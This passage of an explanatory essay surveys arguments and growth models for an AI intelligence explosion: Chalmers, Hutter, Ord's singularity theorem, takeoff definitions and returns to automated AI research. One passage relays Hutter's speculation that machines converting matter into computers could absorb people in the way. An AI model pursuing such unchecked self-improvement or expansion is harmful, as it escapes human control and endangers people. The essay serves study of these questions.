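| H = G^(2/3) | 22 | 38 |
| H = 1 + log₁₀ G | 3 | 1,251 |
| H = 2G/(1 + G) | 1.98 | Never, because H stays below 2 |

The second row matches a case Chalmers mentions, in which a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G. The third row also satisfies his condition, although reasoning lags so far behind that few people would call the result an explosion of reasoning. Only the fourth row fails to satisfy it.

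This version of the argument doesn't specify which ability G is, and Pigliucci was right that someone has to. Programming is a plausible candidate, since better programmers can write better software for training models. But building a better model also requires choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. Chalmers allows for this by letting two capacities amplify each other. If AI research needs both programming and judgement, though, a machine that improves only at programming may not start the process.

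### The correlation obstacle

Programming ability might explode without any other ability of interest rising with it, a possibility Chalmers calls the correlation obstacle. People care about an intelligence explosion because they care about particular abilities, such as doing science, making weapons, bringing about peace and being happy. Few of these amplify themselves. Becoming better at making peace, for example, doesn't make a system better at building peacemakers. Such abilities will explode only if they depend on one that does amplify itself, which Chalmers thinks is more plausible for science than for happiness.

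He has two replies. First, the correlation needs to hold in only one type of system, if designers can keep building systems of that type. Second, G can raise H indirectly, by raising the ability to create systems with H. A brilliant programmer who knows no medicine might write a program that diagnoses diseases well. Similarly, an explosion of design ability might produce happy systems without making the designers happier, if the designers chose to build them.

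A weakness of the second reply is that programming skill alone isn't enough to build a good diagnostic program. The programmer also needs medical records and a way to tell good diagnoses from bad ones. Chalmers considered it an open question how strongly abilities correlate, but he suspected that enough of them would correlate to make any intelligence explosion interesting.

### What an explosion would look like

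Hutter asked in 2012 how an explosion of intelligence would differ from an explosion of speed. He imagined a simulated society that speeds up together with its surroundings. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, only the society's speed explodes. For its intelligence to explode, its members would have to start achieving goals they previously could not.

Hutter also argued that people outside such a society would probably not see the whole explosion, whether it went inward or outward. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter computes faster and faster. Outsiders would soon be unable to follow the results, both because of the speed and because efficiently compressed information looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it. In an outward explosion, the machines turn more and more matter into computers, and outsiders would have to get out of the way or be absorbed.

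Chalmers agreed, but he expected an explosion to be more visible than Hutter did. Even an inward one would probably affect the outside world, and an outward one might allow a brief period of interaction first, or might bring sudden death. The participants would probably notice too, because they could compare themselves with processes that had not accelerated, and because new algorithms would change how they thought as well as how fast. Since the boundary between speed and intelligence is blurred, Chalmers proposed separating faster hardware from better algorithms, which is easier, and then stipulating which counts as an increase in intelligence.

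### Narrow and broad capabilities

An intelligence explosion confined to an AI company might consist almost entirely of better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how this could happen while the wider economy hardly changes. It distinguishes a narrow capability, which helps improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Better algorithms improve both, but only the narrow capability feeds back into the search for better algorithms, so the loop can run without the broad ones.

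The strength of each link in the model is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1 per cent. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the flow of further improvements by 1.2 per cent, counting both the direct effect of better algorithms and their effect through the narrow capability. The flow then grows faster than the stock it adds to, so efficiency rises by a larger percentage each year than the year before, even if the company hires nobody and buys no chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs whenever this combined elasticity exceeds 1, and the calculation does not include broad capabilities.

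Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how the link from algorithms to broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. Suppose each 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2 per cent but weakens that link by 0.3 per cent. The growth rate of broad capabilities then falls by 0.1 per cent. AI research would be speeding up, while the abilities that matter to the economy would still be improving, but more and more slowly.

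This is the correlation obstacle in a form that researchers could in principle measure, though it is difficult to put capabilities on a numerical scale. It also shows that Chalmers's loose link is weaker than it looks, because an ability can be certain to reach any given level eventually without its growth ever accelerating.

A lack of training data might weaken the broad link between progress in one ability and progress in others. Ordinary scaling might take models past human researchers at optimising algorithms, a well-defined task of a kind computers already do very well, while there was still too little data to train them for other practical work.

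A similar split can occur within AI research. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute for that process almost to zero, the total falls by nearly half and efficiency nearly doubles. Further progress then depends on the process that AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A low ceiling on improvement has the same effect. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50 per cent efficient, its efficiency can at most double.

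They expect AI to give the biggest boost to research whose results are easy to verify, such as making finished models run more efficiently. A new network architecture is harder to judge. They also concede that their sharp division between narrow and broad is a strong simplification. The narrow side might include much of mathematics and programming in general, because those results are also easy to check.

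### Mathematics and open-ended work in late 2026

AI has since progressed very fast in mathematics. In mid-2025 its headline achievement was a gold-medal score in a competition for high-school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that in the few months before December 2026, AIs and people with heavy AI assistance solved dozens of open problems. In one of the recent results, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

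On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 per cent of these results were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples, so OpenAI's model did much more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures. It attempted about 4,000 problems and failed on roughly nine in ten.

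Proofs suit training that rewards checkable results, because people can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, for 42 per cent of the results. After training, the same check can discard the model's failed attempts. No comparable check exists for a business strategy or a plan for reforming a hospital. The effects may take years to appear, and even then people may disagree about whether the plan caused them.

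The lack of checkable results is a separate problem from slow adoption, because it limits what the systems can learn to do, however eager people are to use them. On adoption, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities.

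In computer security, AI also seems to have increased the number of discoveries faster than their importance. Reports of software flaws have risen sharply in 2026, and AI tools get credit for most of the additional reports in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of internet software. But *Q* (2026), a note on how far discovery has accelerated, points out that the more severe categories of flaw generally show less acceleration. Databases of flaws that attackers have actually exploited are also growing much more slowly than databases of known flaws, though this is weaker evidence because defenders may be repairing flaws before anyone can use them.

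The economic evidence is harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This could be because broad capabilities lag behind, or because firms have capable systems but are slow to use them.

Some of the apparent gap between checkable and open-ended work may also come from measurement, because solved problems are easy to count and there is no comparable record of whether a model's advice has become wiser. The evidence that progress in mathematics has been rapid is therefore much stronger than the evidence that progress elsewhere has been slow.

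Mathematics also tests only part of the narrow-capability model. The October results show that ability can rise very quickly across a large field in which people can check the answers. They don't by themselves show that the loop is accelerating, because proving theorems is not AI research.

### Whether the gains would spill over

A single discovery by a narrow system could broaden the acceleration to other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that is trying only to improve its benchmark scores and finds an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its weights while in use. Open-ended work offers little graded practice, so a model using this algorithm could improve at it quickly.

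This is Chalmers's second reply in modern terms. The optimiser doesn't have to be good at open-ended work if it can build something that is. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, is a modest precedent. It could only play Go, but its developers soon adapted the method to chess. AI might also help produce the missing practice by designing better training environments, which developers are only beginning to learn to do.

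Knowledge can also spread through people. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool for analysing signals, but the improvement is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. Still, he argues that advances in mathematics eventually lead to advances in science and technology, and that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers would find new uses for them, some practical. This takes time because people have to understand the ideas first. It would be quicker if AI could also understand and apply them, but that is closer to open-ended work.

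The main argument against spillover concerns training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data, through better filtering of text and large sums spent on examples and practice tasks. If he is right, a system that only rewrites training code addresses only the smaller source of improvement. For open-ended work, the data would have to come from clients, patients and managers, and would accumulate only as fast as their ordinary activities produce it.

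The loop might also keep producing only the kind of progress it started with. Cunningham and colleagues think AI researchers could become very good at raising benchmark scores but remain poor at the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments, or acquire "vision" and "taste". Each generation would then be better than the last at optimising what people can already measure, without getting better at deciding what else to try.

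They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, and the late-2026 evidence fits that view. The evidence is less informative about how long the gap between abilities would last, since a single general discovery about learning could close it. An early sign of gains spreading to other abilities would be AI making large contributions to the parts of its own development that take substantial resources to verify, such as new architectures.

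## What kind of growth counts as an explosion

Whichever ability feeds back into its own improvement, the shape of its growth depends on how strong the feedback is. Call the level of that ability *A*. Most mathematical models of recursive self-improvement use some version of this equation:

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*ᵖ

The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the power *p* sets how much improvement speeds up as *A* rises. If *p* is 0, *A* grows by the same amount every year, however large it already is. If *p* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the rate of improvement, and *A* grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If *p* is 2, doubling *A* quadruples the rate. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, a combined elasticity above 1, amounts to *p* being above 1.

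### Why a power above 1 leads to infinity

These cases are easiest to compare by how long each doubling takes. Going from 2 to 4 is twice as far as going from 1 to 2, but improvement is also 2ᵖ times as fast, so each doubling takes 2 ÷ 2ᵖ times as long as the one before it. When *p* is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. When *p* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, though *A* still grows without limit. When *p* is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

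| Power *p* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years to grow 1,024-fold | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 1,023 | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 | Never |
| 1 | The same | 10 | Never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 times | 2.0 | 2 |

Growth in the last three rows is hyperbolic. If *A* starts at *A*₀, it reaches infinity after a time of 1 ÷ ((*p* − 1) × *k* × *A*₀ᵖ⁻¹). In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the broader term "singular growth" for any growth that would pass every finite level before some fixed date.

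In the roboticist Hans Moravec's models, growth becomes explosive if computer speed rises even slightly faster than in proportion to knowledge. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) first assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add it at a pace proportional to their own speed, speed reaches infinity at a fixed date, a singularity. Moravec thought the assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. With computers adding the knowledge, growth was only exponential when speed was proportional to knowledge, but a singularity still occurred when speed rose with the square of knowledge. The sequel, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's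 Technological Singularity* (2003), shows that any power above 1 produces a singularity. Lowering the power towards 1 only postpones the date. With a power of 1.01 and a first doubling of one year, speed reaches infinity in about 145 years.

Ord explains how economists' models of research can give a *p* above 1 even though good ideas get harder to find. If better algorithms let the same chips run proportionately more AI researchers, *A* counts twice, as the knowledge the researchers build on and as the size of the workforce. In these models *p* = 1 + λ − β. λ (lambda) is the percentage by which research speeds up when the workforce grows by 1 per cent. It is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way and duplicate work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, *p* is 1.3. If β is 0.8, *p* is 0.9 and the acceleration fades. Only measurements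 of the returns to research can settle which case is real. Ord also notes that *A* in these models is the efficiency of AI, so they describe an explosion of labour more than of intelligence. He treats them as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

### Why nobody expects the infinity

The most famous attempt to fit such a curve to data used the world's population. In 1960, *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted the equation to population estimates spanning two millennia and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they used 24 estimates, and the best fit had a power of about 2. In 1994, halfway to the date, the population was above the fitted curve. But growth was already changing, and falling fertility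 broke the trend long before 2026, as *singularity as phase transition* (2011) explains. The date has now passed, though Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster never really believed people would multiply to infinity in 66 years.

People who model intelligence explosions don't take the infinities in their models literally. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes in a literal one. Chalmers pointed out that finite energy would rule one out, even in a universe without relativity or quantum mechanics. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. In his own model, he thought infinity was "a bit high" but growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that friction in natural systems typically slows such growth far short of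 the singularity, producing an S-shaped curve.

A hyperbola can still be a useful model. It rises so steeply near the end that it could describe growth accurately across many orders of magnitude and be wrong only about the final months.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With the power equation, any growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation, because growth can be faster than exponential without being singular if the rate of improvement is instead proportional to *A* × log *A*. The base-2 logarithm of *A* is the number of times *A* has doubled since it was 1. Each doubling comes faster than the last, and the number of doublings grows exponentially.

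If that number doubles every year and *A* starts at 2, *A* is 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three, 65,536 after four and more than four billion after five. This double exponential eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential. It is still finite on every date, because its doubling times shrink roughly in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and the sum of that series grows without limit, though very slowly.

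The general test applies to any rule linking *A* to its rate of improvement. The time each small gain takes is the size of the gain divided by the rate at that level of *A*. Growth is singular if these times add up to a finite total as *A* goes to infinity. A rate of *A* × log *A* just fails this test, but *A* × (log *A*)² passes it. Moravec found both results in 2003.

A growth rule like *A* × log *A* could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises slightly as the community grows, in proportion to log *A*. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this form for a similar reason and thought historical data already showed a double exponential. But the range of rules between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and a little duplication of effort could push growth out of it.

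*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without bound but are finite at every moment. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. In one of the paper's examples, machines take over all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate, which leads to Type I. If machines also take over the production of new ideas, and existing ideas make new ones easier to find, the result is Type II. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) makes the same distinction and uses "singularity" only for the second case.

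### The time it takes to go round the loop

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, but an actual AI system has to be finished before it can help build the next one. Ord compares this to audio feedback, where sound from a loudspeaker has to reach the microphone before it can be amplified again. If the two were 30 metres apart, the volume would rise in steps about a tenth of a second long.

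The generation time is how long one turn of the loop takes. In Ord's examples, it is seconds for an agent that rewrites the software around it, months for a better way of training models, and decades for a new method of making chips.

Growth in yearly steps is very different from continuous growth. If *A* starts at 1 and improves continuously at a rate of *A*² per year, it reaches infinity at the end of the first year. If it instead improves once a year, by the square of its current value, it is only 2 at that point, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This growth is double exponential, but *A* never becomes infinite. No rule for the size of the gains could change that, because only a finite number of yearly steps come before any date, and each adds a finite amount.

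The same is true if the steps take a day or a second, as long as they never get shorter than some minimum. Human population has a limit of this kind. *1960*, a blog post on von Foerster's forecast, points out that the population can at most double every generation, even in ideal conditions.

For singular growth, then, generation times have to shrink towards zero, and Ord's Singularity Theorem states how fast. *A* has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

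- The generation times, added up over infinitely many turns, come to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps.
- *A* would pass every finite level if the loop turned often enough. This is the boundlessness condition.

The proof has three cases. If the first condition fails, only finitely many turns happen before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the second fails, *A* stays below some ceiling however many turns there are. If both hold, all the turns are over by a fixed date, and *A* passes every level before then.

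Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … shrink too slowly, since their sum grows without limit. Times of 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 … shrink fast enough, adding up to about 1.64. With those times, the gains in *A* don't need to grow from one generation to the next. Adding 1 each time is sufficient, and so is adding 1, then ½, then ⅓, and so on. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily make the next one shorter.

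Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases, which also show that singular growth needn't be fast. In the first, the *n*th turn takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. Starting from 1, *A* has 620 digits after four turns, which take just over two years, but there is no singularity. In the second, the *n*th turn takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds 1/*n*. *A* becomes infinite after about 100.6 years, but halfway through that time it has risen by only about 69. Anyone living through the first case would call it an explosion, while the second would hardly attract attention for most of a century.

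### Solomonoff's doublings with a minimum time

In the speed explosion that Solomonoff inspired, doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. This growth meets both of Ord's conditions and reaches infinity at year 4. It could not reach infinity in finite time if every doubling took at least three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips.

| Year | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
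|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

With the minimum, speed is only 32 times its starting value when it would otherwise have become infinite. From then on it grows exponentially, multiplying by 16 every year, which is still extremely fast. The two columns are identical until three months before one becomes infinite, so someone who had measured speed perfectly for three years and nine months couldn't have told which path it was on.

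Solomonoff's 1985 equations are continuous and describe the number of minds. Computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the research community, and a steady budget buys more artificial researchers as prices fall. In his baseline case, a year's budget at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community of computer scientists, and the research community becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of the budget this takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5, less than five times as long as in the baseline. The equations include no delay between spending the money and having the researchers at work, and adding even a short fixed delay would remove the infinity.

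### From one exponential to another

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Very short loops exist, but each loop improves only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so the loop probably runs out of useful changes if everything else stays the same. In practice, the minimum generation time depends on computing power, data and waiting time.

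If the generation time has a minimum and each turn still improves *A* by a constant percentage, an intelligence explosion would begin as exponential growth at the speed of human researchers. As AI took over more of the work, the generation time would fall, making growth faster than exponential. Once the generation time reached its minimum, growth would be exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Eventually *A* would approach some ceiling and level off.

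Most of the increase might come in the second exponential phase. If human researchers double *A* every year and the automated loop doubles it every month, growth goes from twofold a year to 4,096-fold a year. The growth rate rises during the transition between the two phases, then levels off. A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to the transition would wrongly predict that *A* would become infinite, but would be right to expect a dramatic change.

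An intelligence explosion might also end at a lower level than people tend to assume. Even an optimal neural network could be far less capable than the best possible design for the same computing power, and a very intelligent system could lack the data to learn certain skills. Ord concludes that an explosion might end well below the limits of intelligence, and that different explosions could end at different levels.

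In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But he doesn't think the absence of an explosion would make automated AI research safe. A tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year, even if the curve of progress kept the same shape.

### When the measure creates the singularity

A system that gets 90 per cent of its tasks right and improves by two percentage points a year would make no mistakes after five years. Its success rate would rise in a straight line, but its average number of tasks per failure would go from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25, 50 and then infinity. This second curve is a hyperbola with a power of 2, meaning that it grows at a rate proportional to the square of its current value.

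Ord compares time between failures with percentage correct to show that some quantities can reach infinity without anything strange happening. Hutter's rescaled chess scores work the same way. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity. For decades, their equation for black holes had a singularity at the outer boundary, until they established that it came from their choice of coordinates.

The evaluation organisation METR publishes time horizons for AI models, which resemble a time between failures. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in the test, however long they were. It might still be unable to learn from a few examples or have original ideas, and another system might solve much harder tasks with less computing power.

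Milder changes of scale can also change what kind of growth we seem to see. Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, are logarithmic in the odds of winning. A chess program whose Elo rating rises steadily is therefore exponentially improving its odds against a fixed opponent, and both descriptions are equally correct. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines more and better chips with more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They say this could mean linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or anything in between.

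Whether growth is "faster than exponential" depends on the scale, because the logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential. A singularity, in which a measure *A* passes every number before a certain date, survives this change of scale because the logarithm of *A* also passes every number before that date. The singularity disappears only on a scale with a maximum, such as a percentage, or on one that includes abilities *A* doesn't measure. For example, effective compute could in principle go to infinity while a system still performed poorly at work whose results nobody can check.

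### What rising growth rates can prove

Suppose a measure of AI ability, *A*, grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Under the power equation, this would look like the start of hyperbolic growth. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, *A* is about 310 times its starting value after a year and remains finite at every later date.

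Whether growth reaches a singularity depends on the whole future course of the loop, which no one can infer from a finite stretch of data. Rising growth rates might stop rising when generation times reach their minimum, and falling rates might stop falling when someone finds a better method. Ord therefore treats a measured power above 1 as weak evidence for an explosion and a power below 1 as weak evidence against one. Measurement error adds to the uncertainty, because the outcome near the threshold depends on differences in intelligence far smaller than anyone can measure.

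It would help to know how generation times are changing, because a loop that still takes as long as it did three years ago can't be heading for a singularity, however large its gains. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times. Doubling time is a poor substitute because it can shrink towards zero as the gain from each turn of the loop grows, even if each turn takes as long as before.

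### Fast and slow takeoff

Arguments about how quickly AI would go from minor to overwhelming influence mostly call this transition a "takeoff". In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). These definitions don't specify when a takeoff starts or ends.

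In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience. The abrupt acceleration in a fast takeoff also has few precedents. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for doublings more than four times as fast as any before them. It found only two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one in the preceding six thousand years, around the beginnings of agriculture.

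"Slow" here means gradual, and gradual growth can still be explosive. If world output followed the power equation with *p* at 2, successive doublings would take four years, two years and one year. Under Christiano's test this would be a slow takeoff, although output would go to infinity only four years after the four-year doubling ended. It would count as fast only if each doubling took less than a quarter as long as the one before, which requires *p* to be above 3. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that the label misleads people, since a smooth takeoff may well be over sooner in calendar time.

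A takeoff can also be fast by Christiano's test even if the technology develops gradually. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI improves steadily but makes up a tiny share of the economy until shortly before it transforms everything. World output would then jump with little warning.

A third definition measures the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could do all of them, rather than measuring output. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives about a 50 per cent chance that this would take less than three years, assuming general AI arrives by 2100. The chance falls to about 30 per cent for going from 20 to 100 per cent of AI research tasks in the same time. The author expects AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so AI that could do 20 per cent of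 the world's cognitive tasks would already be speeding up its own development.

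## Whether automated research would keep speeding up

When AI systems do AI research, each advance makes the research workforce larger or more capable, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, which makes the next advance harder to find. Progress keeps speeding up only while the gains in the workforce outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### Effort and difficulty

Bostrom expressed this balance in *Superintelligence* as a ratio:

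rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. People supply all the effort at first, but as the system takes over its own development, optimization power rises with the system's intelligence.

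If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom got hyperbolic growth by assuming instead that recalcitrance falls, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort to gain one more unit of intelligence. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), the first doubling in Bostrom's example takes 7.5 months, and intelligence has risen a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

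Bostrom justified the falling recalcitrance with Moore's law. If computers double in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the last, so the effort per unit of added capacity halves.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the unknown quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A mind can invest in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the return is the extra thinking it can do in the next round. He complained that hardly anyone had treated Good's thesis formally. He didn't offer a number for the returns, but proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would refute it.

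### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he rejects the growth rates that the intelligence explosion argument assumes. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The first fish are easy to catch, and the rest are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that US regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

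In his view, replacing people with AI wouldn't do much to change this, because AI would be searching for the same remaining ideas. He grants that human research slows down partly because there is more existing knowledge to master, and that AI could master it more easily. But even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities that have improved fastest. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but it would be odd to say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. He expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow progress further. He says that a claim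 so far outside ordinary experience needs strong evidence, and that Bostrom's is weak. For example, Bostrom suggested that a system might improve rapidly by absorbing the Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already has that knowledge, which "has only taken us so far".

He thinks Bostrom also misread Moore's law, because the effort behind it grew greatly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

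These figures weaken Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. Doubling every two years between 1971 and 2014 would have increased transistor density about three million times. The effort per doubling rose 18-fold, but the effort per extra transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom defined recalcitrance per unit, so by this measure it did fall, though somewhat more slowly than he assumed. If the chips themselves had done the research, and the workforce had grown in proportion to their density, it would have grown about three million times, when 18 times was enough to keep density doubling every two years.

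Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with an explosion, and Thorstad himself notes that many models of explosive growth include them. The outcome depends on how steeply returns diminish, and a list of fields where ideas have become harder to find isn't enough to determine that.

His point about intelligence is harder to answer, since having three million times as many transistors is not the same as having three million times as many researchers. A feedback loop in software avoids part of this problem, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, and copies can be counted without a scale of intelligence. But doubling the number of copies may not double the amount of useful research, so a model has to account for duplicated effort as well as for new ideas becoming harder to find.

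### A model with both effects

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing, and Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle.

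Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last: two, then three, then four and a half. Because the workforce also doubles each time, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the doublings speed up only if each takes less than twice as many papers as the one before. If each takes exactly twice as many, the doubled workforce finishes it in the same time as the last.

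The general version comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe economic growth:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *I*^λ ÷ *A*^β

For AI research, *A* is the efficiency of the software and *I* is the amount of research effort. The constant θ (theta) scales the rate of progress. As in the models Ord describes, λ accounts for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. With a λ of 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

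If AI does all the research, the research effort is the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run, which is computing power multiplied by *A*. If computing power is fixed, the equation then gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^λ ÷ *A*^β, or *A*^(λ − β). The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ ÷ β is greater than 1. This is the same as *p* being above 1 in the power equation, since *p* = 1 + λ − β.

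The table takes λ as 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling under full automation takes one month.

| Returns to research *r* | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth after 6 months | Growth after 12 months | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 11% longer | 29-fold | 270-fold | Never |
| 1 | 0.6 | The same | 64-fold | 4,096-fold | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 7% shorter | 170-fold | 12 million-fold | 15 months |
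| 1.4 | 0.43 | 11% shorter | 670-fold | – | 9 months |

The starting pace matters as much as *r*. If the first doubling took a year, the limit for an *r* of 1.2 would be about 15 years away, and other things would almost certainly have changed by then. If it took a month, efficiency would grow 270-fold in the first year with an *r* of 0.8, even though progress would be slowing.

λ also matters separately. It doesn't affect which side of the line a given *r* falls on, but it does affect how strongly growth bends. With no duplicated effort (a λ of 1), an *r* of 1.2 makes each doubling 11 per cent shorter than the last and brings the limit forward from 15 months to about nine.

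The model does not distinguish between the efficiency of training an AI system and the efficiency of running it. Researchers usually measure training efficiency, but the number of copies a company can run depends on running efficiency. Eth and Davidson argue that the two improve at similar rates. In image recognition, OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

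### What *r* has been in other industries

People can estimate *r* from the past progress of human researchers, before AI does any research. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, *I*^λ must grow at the same rate as *A*^β, so *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This estimate doesn't require separate values for λ and β.

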